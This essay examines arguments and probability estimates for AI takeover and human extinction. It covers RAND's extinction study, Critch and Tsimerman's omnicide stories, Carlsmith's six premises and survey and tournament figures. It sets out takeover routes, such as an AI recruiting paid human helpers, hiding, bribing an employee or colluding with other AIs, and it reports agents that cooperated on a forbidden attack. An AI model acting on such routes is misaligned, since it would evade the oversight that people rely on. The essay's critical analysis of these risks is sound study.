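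Barak and Edelman therefore distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, where others can test the design before building it, from long-term ones, such as leading a company for a decade. They expect AI to be far better than people at short-term goals but to have a much smaller advantage at long-term ones. In their thought experiment, a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competes with a firm run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the all-AI firm would have a large advantage.

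Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish army test scores. Men who went on to run large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. If leadership depended mainly on processing information fast, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. These data are weak evidence about AI because they compare people with other people, not with a system that can read every message in a company and make thousands of decisions at once. Boards may also choose chief executives for reasons that have little to do with how well they plan.

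Chaos is also a much bigger obstacle to a plan like Sable's plague, where a long series of events has to go right, than to a plan that can change along the way. A sailor can cross an ocean without a forecast for the whole voyage by changing course when the weather changes. An AI could similarly collect money, copies of itself and allies, which would be useful in most futures, and decide later how to use them. One reader of the essay objected that an AI would need to find only one long-term strategy that gave it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that there are none.

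Barak and Edelman's argument about training has held up less well. If every step of a task carries a 1% chance of a dead end, 37% of attempts at a 100-step task succeed, but only 0.004% of attempts at a 1,000-step task do. An AI that learns from successful attempts would have almost nothing to learn from on the longer task. In 2022 they could say that this kind of training had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. AI agents have since learned to complete programming tasks that take a person many hours. But a trainer can run a programming task thousands of times and check the results, which isn't possible with ten years of politics.

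Barak and Edelman also think the AI's real opponents would be people helped by AIs with only short-term goals. They note that teams of humans and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that the human partner presumably became unnecessary once the programs improved enough. That precedent is discouraging, but it applies only to the extent that governing resembles chess, where both sides see the whole board and the rules never change.

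Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could help settle the matter. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that only matched the best human teams at forecasting would be consistent with the first prediction, but one that clearly beat them would refute it. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about persuasion. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help.

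But an AI wouldn't have to persuade everyone. If one person in a million would knowingly help it, it could find 8,000 helpers among the world's eight billion people. They could sign leases and open bank accounts, while millions of others kept the power stations running as their job. People who accepted good wages from an AI also wouldn't see themselves as acting against their own interests. A limit on the AI's ability to persuade people would therefore matter most once they knew what they were working for and had to decide whether to stop.

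### What RAND found about extinction

An AI that killed everyone would no longer need human cooperation. A 2025 RAND study examined whether an AI could do this. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for such a scenario. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, because killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and they thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

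The team examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate. It found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, although a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. It couldn't rule out extinction from disease, but couldn't determine whether it was likely. Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis, because the team judged it a true extinction threat. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team nevertheless found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

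In all three cases an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- a way to keep running without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but stresses how hard each attempt at extinction would be. The study includes no estimate of how probable such an AI is, so nobody can turn its conclusion into a percentage.

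The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, objected that RAND had set the wrong test. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that won control in a similar way could kill the survivors later, by any method and at any speed it chose.

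The objection is right about the order of events. RAND's finding that extinction is hard doesn't show that takeover is hard, and a takeover would make extinction easier. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and had shown that it could destroy another city. They knew who was attacking them and how to surrender. An undetected AI can't accept a surrender, so it would first have to reveal itself and then convince people that its threats were real. The occupation of the Netherlands also ended after five years because outside armies defeated Germany, and no such army would exist if an AI controlled the whole world.

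The Observatory also objects that RAND tried to guess what something much smarter than its researchers would do, and had no reason to stop at three methods. A reader of the reply answered that critics should describe a method RAND had missed. Neither side can settle this, because RAND's list isn't exhaustive, but the possibility of another method isn't evidence that one exists.

### Routes that need no secret coup

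RAND started from the weapons an AI might use, whereas *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from who, if anyone, intends to kill. In it, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman divide AI-related omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, into five categories and tell a story for each.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | What stays secret |
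|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over work and politics. Farming becomes unprofitable and most people starve | Nothing essential |
| States | Countries program drone fleets to strike back automatically, and each clash sets off a larger one | Nothing essential |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a disease | The company's weapons programme |
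| Individuals | A small group uses AI to rehearse a worldwide attack in simulations | The group's plans |
| An AI | Two AIs announce that they control the internet and many robots. They win a war with human help and later kill the survivors | A bribe at the start, and a robot economy near the end |

Only the last story has an AI that seizes power for itself, and that AI makes its takeover public. An AI that runs a social media service bribes an employee of another company to hand over a more capable system. After the two AIs announce their takeover, more than a few percent of people, but less than half, accept them as the new government and fight on their side. The AIs gain power over people by recruiting some of them against the others, as human rulers usually have.

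The story in which nobody intends to kill differs most from the hidden coup. In it, people give robots jobs, then rights, then political office, and many people benefit at each step. By the time people protest, they have neither the money nor the votes to change anything. Better network security wouldn't prevent this, because no AI breaks into anything.

Critch and Tsimerman offer these stories as answers to the question "But how?", and don't claim that any of them is likely. Their five categories cover every possible case by definition, so their completeness doesn't raise the probability. The taxonomy shows that the hidden coup is only one of several routes to catastrophe, so refuting it leaves the others open, and a person can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without believing in the coup.

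### One AI or several

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage requires that nobody else has anything comparable. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this idea in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. To overpower the world, one project would have to grow from a small part of the economy to something stronger than all the rest before others could copy it. Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small improvements made in many places. Firms buy, copy and sell these improvements, so a project that relied on its own discoveries would be competing against the combined discoveries of everyone else.

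The market in late 2026 looks more like Hanson's picture than Bostrom's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models close to the frontier, and open-weight models follow some months behind. This is good evidence that no company has gained a runaway lead so far, but weaker evidence about the future, partly because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them and because a lead of a few months could come to matter much more.

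Suppose the leading company is four months ahead when its AI starts making research ten times as fast. By the time a rival reaches the same point, the leader has done research that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. With a two-week lead, it would have done less than five months' worth. Whether a small lead becomes decisive depends on how much AI speeds up research and how quickly rivals can copy or steal the results. Slow experiments and chip shortages would reduce the speed-up. In the discussion of MIRI's essay, one reader argued that if AIs roughly as good as people exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the later systems will appear in a world that already has capable AI to help defend it.

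Karnofsky has a different reply to those who rely on a balance of power. He thinks the balance that matters is between all AIs and all people, so having many AIs doesn't help if they side with one another. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart side with one another in this way. But two AIs with different aims are also rivals, and people have things to offer an AI that helps them, including legal property and a reliable supply of electricity.

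Conspiring with other AIs would add a risk of exposure. If an AI needs five separately developed systems to join it, and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that none reports it is 33% (0.8^5). This calculation doesn't apply to copies of one model, which may all make the same choice. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running OpenAI's models worked together on the Hugging Face attack, which shows that agents from one company can cooperate on a forbidden activity without a person telling them to. Those agents shared a task and a maker, so the attack is weak evidence about whether Claude would join a plot by GPT or report it. If Claude did report the plot, people would have to decide which AI to believe.

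## Where the probability figures come from

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", which means by about 2036. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company and had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", or by about 2030. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's post correctly but a few lines later describes it as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030. This makes the claim much more alarming, because the same total risk over four years instead of ten means about two and a half times as much risk per year.

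*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces both posts, but its opening changes other details, giving the figure as 10% and adding the condition "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post contains no such condition and gives the figure as "more than 10%". That is only a minimum, so someone who believed the chance was 60% could have written the same words.

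### Figures that answer different questions

Hubinger's post specifies an outcome and a deadline, but many of the best-known figures lack one or both. Scribner collects several of these, including some for "doom", which can mean anything from a loss of control to extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds estimates from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a warning without a number in November 2026, according to Forbes Australia.

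| Who | When | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Marcus Williams | Reported September 2026 | 70%, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Human extinction | Within three years |
| Geoffrey Irving | Reported October 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | 10% to 20% | "Doom", not defined | None given |
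| Dario Amodei | Reported September 2026 | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Reported September 2026 | 99.99% | "Doom", not defined | None given |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Reported September 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", not defined | None given |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | "high risk" | AI takeover | Within three years |

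Ranking these people from most to least worried makes little sense. Amodei's range is higher than Hinton's, but the two may have different events in mind. The takeover Christiano describes need not kill anyone, so a person could agree with him and still put the chance of extinction within three years at 1%. A reader can get a number from LeCun's comparison only by first estimating the probability of nuclear war.

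Deadlines make a large difference when comparing these figures. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, while Williams's 70% over three years would be about 33% a year. Williams's figure also assumes no regulation or slowdown. Someone who accepted it, but saw a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown and no danger in that case, would put the overall risk at 35%.

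Every figure in the table is a personal estimate, and other people can't check how the speaker got from what they know to a number. Hubinger's reason was that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to develop one. That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't explain why the figure is 10% rather than 3% or 40%. Three other methods show more of how people arrived at their figures, though that doesn't necessarily give those figures a better basis.

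### A survey of AI researchers

A survey puts one question to many people instead of relying on those who volunteer their views. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest such survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the autumn of 2023 they contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences in the previous year, and 2,778 replied. They gave three versions of a question about extinction to different, randomly chosen groups.

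| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median is the middle answer, so at least half of the first group said 5% or less. The mean is three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. So a journalist could report the same survey as "the typical researcher says 5%", "the average estimate is 16%" or "almost half say at least one in ten", and each would be roughly accurate.

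The group asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI gave higher probabilities, on average, than the group asked about extinction caused by AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because the first outcome is one case of the second and can't be more probable. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 edition of the survey had the same pattern. Mentioning a particular way for things to go wrong seems to have made respondents more worried.

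Wording had an even bigger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116, although the two questions describe almost the same achievement. Grace and colleagues say such effects are a reason to doubt the accuracy of even the combined answers. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some other rare events as examples.

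Only 15% of the people contacted took part. That is normal for a survey of this size, but the results could overstate concern if worried researchers were more likely to answer. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to put the risk at 10% or more, the lowest of the three shares would drop from 41% to 24% for the field as a whole. Nobody knows whether non-respondents were less worried, and they could equally have been more worried.

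The answers depend at least as much on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University in which the audience of a talk on AI and extinction answered a slightly altered version of the question. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend, so it was not a random sample, and AI also advanced during the more than two years between the surveys.

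Experts who are more familiar with the arguments tend to give higher estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that those who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe, and Grace and colleagues likewise found higher estimates among people who had thought more about the risks. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it can't show whether the field's median is too low because most researchers haven't studied the problem or the specialists' median is too high because worry drew them to it.

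The survey is also old for this field. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, about three years after the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions a further edition, run in 2024, with results "coming soon".

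More recently, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates but widened the uncertainty around them, mostly toward higher risk. The models trained on much of the same human writing, which includes a great many articles giving figures of around 10%, so their estimates are far from independent.

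### A tournament with rewards

Survey respondents can answer in seconds and never hear why others disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried to correct this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in scored contests), and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

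The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For extinction from any cause by 2100, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 6% for experts across all fields and 1% for superforecasters. The superforecasters were less worried in general, but the gap was proportionally wider for AI.

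Shendruk reports that the answers behind these medians ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group. A discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before the end of 2030 as one in a million, although one superforecaster said 10%.

The 3% from the tournament and the 5% from the survey are closer than they look, and one person could consistently give both answers, because the tournament's question was narrower. It counted only extinction by 2100, whereas the survey also counted permanent disempowerment and, in its most widely used version, had no deadline.

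*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports large disagreements and "minimal convergence", although the organisers had hoped that months of discussion would bring participants closer together. The experts and superforecasters had read each other's arguments and were offered a reward for accuracy, but most didn't change their estimates much. This suggests that the disagreement isn't due to one side missing a fact that the other could have pointed out. It also makes the medians hard to use, because averaging 3% and 0.38% would give a figure that neither group believed.

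The organisers could not directly reward accuracy on the extinction question, because nobody could collect a prize in 2100 for a correct prediction. They therefore also asked dozens of shorter-term questions that they could score within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress when answering these questions, and that superforecasters underestimated it the most.

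### Carlsmith's six steps

Surveys and tournaments don't require participants to show how they got from their beliefs to a number. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to do so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper divides the path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

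The AI systems in question outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith's premises partly overlap with the six premises of the takeover argument set out earlier.

| Carlsmith's premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product | Lower estimates | Higher estimates |
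|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 20% | 60% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 50% | 80% |
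| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 20% | 60% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | | **0.7%** | **20%** |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each estimate. For example, Carlsmith assigns the fourth premise 65% because careless companies would probably use risky systems and pressure others to follow. The other 35% allows for the possibility that smaller accidents would frighten people into acting before a larger one happens, and for everyone's strong interest in avoiding trillion-dollar mistakes. A reader who disagrees can change that number and recalculate the overall probability.

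The last two columns show the effect of lowering, then raising, the first five estimates by 10 to 20 percentage points and leaving the sixth unchanged. The resulting totals differ by a factor of about 30, even though few people could say with confidence that 60% was reasonable for one of these premises and 40% was not. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood" and on which considerations came to mind.

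By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the total to more than 10%, but the updated paper gave no new figures for the separate premises. Raising the third and fifth premises from 40% to 57% each is enough to double the earlier total. The total also nearly doubles, to 9.9%, for someone who has since come to regard the first two premises as settled, even if they think the systems would be no more dangerous than they did before.

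Carlsmith warns readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". Carlsmith's friends and colleagues were heavily selected for being worried about AI, and Carlsmith found this bias difficult to correct for. The same bias applies to most people who publish such figures. Carlsmith also worried, more generally, that visions of the future this specific usually turn out to be wrong.

None of the six premises requires secrecy. Carlsmith treats hiding as one of many ways for an AI to gain power, along with earning money and offering useful services, and allows that the AIs might at some point operate in the open. There might also be many rival systems instead of one. The 5% therefore covers hidden takeover and several other routes, so hidden takeover alone must be less probable than that. Participants in the survey and the tournament likewise estimated the chance of an outcome without saying how it would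 come about. All of these figures therefore cover a much larger class of events than a story like Sable's.

### Two opposite errors

People can both overestimate and underestimate the probability of an outcome that requires several things to happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described one of these mistakes in 1983 and called it the conjunction fallacy. They told people about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

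Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others how probable it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this break would also happen. The second group answered with higher probabilities, because an invasion gave a reason for the break. The researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey may have reacted to "human inability to control" AI in a similar way.

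Readers can easily make this error with a story such as *AI 2027*, as with the burglary story, because each event gives a reason for the next. If each of ten events has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%.

Splitting an outcome into steps and multiplying their probabilities can make the total too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy, and Nate Soares raised a similar objection in a reply to Carlsmith. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so with enough steps they can make almost any event look improbable, even if they give no step a low probability. For example, if someone gives 90% to each of ten steps that deserve 99%, the product is about 35% when it should be about 90%.

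When estimating the chance of a later step, it is also hard to fully assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that controlling AI is hard. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before anything has happened, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, controlling AI is probably hard, so the second step now has an 82% chance. If the second also happens, the third has an 89% chance. The correct product is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

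Carlsmith's method avoids this mistake only if each estimate fully accounts for what would follow if the earlier premises were true. For instance, if AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then safety methods and government controls have failed repeatedly. Someone in 2021 choosing 40% for the next step might not have given that enough weight.

Catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore accepts that the product of the premises' probabilities is a minimum and would add a percentage point or two.

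To check whether the number of steps had distorted the result, Carlsmith also divided the argument into three premises, with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith already knew the answer from the longer version and was trying to be consistent. Someone using fewer premises may also overlook some of the conditions, since a single premise such as "the AI takes over" may contain a dozen things that all have to go right for the AI.

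For the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a model based on Carlsmith's, and also to estimate the total directly. The direct estimates of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI, once someone has invented human-level AI, averaged 23.2%. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 people who considered themselves experts to some degree, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the outcome into steps lowered the total, but by much less than people's estimates differed from each other. The comparison can't show which total is closer to the truth, because the direct estimates may be too high for the reason Tversky and Kahneman described.

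### When each step is itself uncertain

Bates's main argument is that, once someone has chosen the steps, overestimates and underestimates of their probabilities don't cancel out when multiplied. People who multiply estimates usually assume that they roughly do. If five steps each have a 60% chance, the product is 7.8%. Raising one of them to 100% brings the product to 13%, but lowering one to 10% cuts it to 1.3%. No later step can make up for a very low one, since none can exceed 100%.

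To see how much this matters, Bates ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the answers together. A simulation might combine one person's view of how hard alignment is with another's view of whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. About half of the simulations produced a risk below 3%. About 5% produced a risk of 50% or more, which raised the average towards 18.7%. Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and offers 1.6% as the best single summary.

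That 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives much more weight to low values than an ordinary average does. The geometric mean of 50% and 0.5% is 5%, while their ordinary average is about 25%. The ordinary average is the right one for deciding how worried to be. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have a condition that kills 50% of people or one that kills 0.5%. The patient's chance of dying is about 25%, even though the patient may well have the milder condition. Bates concedes that people could dispute 1.6% as fair betting odds and doesn't want to overemphasise it. Replacing 18.7% with 1.6% would therefore be a mistake, but 18.7% alone hides the fact that most of the danger comes from a minority of very bad cases.

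The simulations also assume that the answers to different steps are unrelated, and Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when they are related. Someone who thinks alignment is easy probably also thinks that people could contain a misbehaving AI, and mixing that person's answers with a pessimist's produces combinations that nobody in the survey believed. Even a perfect simulation would describe only the range of 42 people's opinions, so the low-risk "worlds" are low-risk according to some of the respondents.

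The estimates for the separate steps are more informative than either average because they show where people disagree. The self-described experts and the whole group gave similar answers about incentives and the difficulty of alignment. But the experts put the chance that an AI with the means to do a lot of damage would go on to disempower humanity at 76%, while the whole group put it at 57%. If the experts had also answered 57% on that step, their total would have fallen from 29.6% to about 22%, closing two-thirds of the gap between the two totals.

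## Whether the figures rest on data, theory or judgement

To settle disagreements like those among Bates's respondents, somebody would have to point to something other than people's opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can do this for human extinction caused by AI. Their argument applies equally to takeover and has four premises:

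1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by counting past cases, by deducing it from a reliable theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.
2. No past cases are similar enough.
3. No theory is reliable enough.
4. Judgement that rests on neither past cases nor theory is guesswork.

If all four premises are true, the published figures are guesses. Premise 1 also applies to surveys and tournaments, because they only collect many people's judgements. The other premises are easier to dispute.

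### Past cases

Forecasters call the set of past cases behind a probability its reference class. A car insurer might start with all drivers in a city, then narrow the set by age or type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no choice of set is uniquely correct. They suggest that for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for twenty years and helped to organise the extinction tournament, defends using reference classes even for events that look unique. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but someone wondering whether Greece would leave could look at failed negotiations, countries that had withdrawn from international agreements, or forced changes of currency.

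AI takeover also has possible reference classes, but they give very different answers. Someone might list 50 inventions that people feared would end the world, none of which did. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate from a short record, adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. This gives 1 in 52, or about 2%, for the next invention. Someone else might list five other human species that shared the planet with ours and died out. The same rule then gives 6 in 7, or about 86%. The list of inventions is also flawed, because nobody would be alive to make it if one of them had ended the world.

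Premise 2 is therefore too strong as stated, but a weaker version is enough to support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Past cases exist, but the answer varies more than fortyfold depending on which ones are used.

A long record of past events doesn't necessarily make an estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the frequency of attacks fell steadily as the number of deaths rose. By extending this trend line to the whole human population, titotal gets a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years, but recommends not taking the figure very seriously. The trend holds over a thousandfold range of deaths, and the estimate extends it over a further ten-millionfold range. If the line bent down very slightly, the answer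 could be a thousand times lower. The slope also changed a good deal during the 50 years.

### Why the asteroid estimate works

Astronomers also extend a trend line, from asteroid impacts they have observed to much larger ones they haven't. Records of thousands of small impacts show how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that researchers can use data from nuclear tests and some physics to work out how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe, by throwing up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide.

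This example uses made-up but reasonable numbers to show how well the method works. Suppose an impact with the energy of one megaton of TNT happens once a century, and each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts six times rarer. An impact of 100,000 megatons then happens about once in 780,000 years, so the chance in any century is about 1 in 7,800. If the true factor is five instead of six, the chance is about 1 in 3,100, and if it is seven, about 1 in 17,000. That error is fairly large, but much smaller than the spread in the extinction tournament, where Narayanan and Kapoor reckon that a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

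Asteroids follow the same physics whatever people do, whereas terrorists find new weapons and police forces respond. titotal points out that even with asteroids, nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect one. Astronomers can leave that question aside and report the risk of an impact if nobody intervenes.

The risk from AI has no natural level independent of what people do. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that AI would not exist without human activity, and that the companies building it also try to make it controllable because customers want a product that does what they ask. Every probability figure for AI takeover therefore includes a forecast of what companies and governments will do, and hearing the figure may lead some of them to act differently.

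*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock. Its AI forecasters predict the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Harford likes that the project includes small disasters, because people can observe them and might learn something about large ones.

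People might learn a lot from smaller AI disasters about accidents and about criminals who use AI. But these disasters would be a poor guide to an AI that behaved well until it was sure of winning, because such an AI would cause few of them. titotal adds that a trend line of deaths caused by AI so far would probably point to a very low risk of extinction, but that it would describe current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

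### Measuring parts of the chain

A good enough theory can support a probability without past cases. Someone who knows that a die is evenly weighted can give the chance of a six without rolling it. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable theory for AI. Several researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain, then making further assumptions about the brain. These assumptions are much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and they don't address whether people would lose control.

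Premise 3 is right about the outcome as a whole, but researchers can measure parts of the process that would lead to it. They already know how many chips one copy of a large model needs and how long human spies tend to stay hidden in a network. They have tested whether models can copy themselves, and they could test how often one company's model reports a plot by another company's model.

Such measurements can still leave the overall probability very uncertain. Suppose a takeover requires six steps, and researchers show that three of them are practically certain. If each of the other three has a probability somewhere between 10% and 90%, the probability of a takeover could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%.

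A measurement is much more useful if it shows that a step is hard, because the whole route can't be more likely than its least likely step. If an AI had only a 0.1% chance of staying hidden for long enough, the hidden route would have at most a 0.1% chance of success, however uncertain the other steps were. This limit wouldn't apply to an open takeover. Experimenters can test only the AI that exists, so somebody still has to judge whether a more capable one would find the step hard.

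### Judgement and degrees of belief

Forecasters in the extinction tournament had to write down their reasons. Some suggested that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run better. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no special knowledge in it that would make the forecasters' hunches better than anyone else's. Shendruk also describes the resulting figure as a hunch expressed as a percentage.

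Many forecasters reply that this misunderstands what a probability is. In the Bayesian view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, so it needs no record of similar events. People who refuse to give a number still have beliefs about the danger, and they act on them when they decide how much caution is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader objected, asking how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

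They accept part of the Bayesian reply, largely agreeing with Scott Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events. They object to these particular probabilities because they find them unreliable and unjustified, though better evidence could change that.

Stating a number also makes it possible to catch contradictions that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI takeover at one in a million and the chance that a rogue AI will shut down a national power grid at 1%. They also say that, after such a blackout, they would raise the chance of takeover to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a blackout followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of takeover already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the original figure.

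But the reply depends on people having a definite degree of belief to report. The answers of the college graduates mentioned earlier are evidence that many don't. According to titotal, their median probability for extinction by AI before 2100 was 2% under one wording of the question and 1 in 30 million under the other. It is hard to say which figure they believed. Perhaps they felt only vaguely that extinction was unlikely until they had to give a number.

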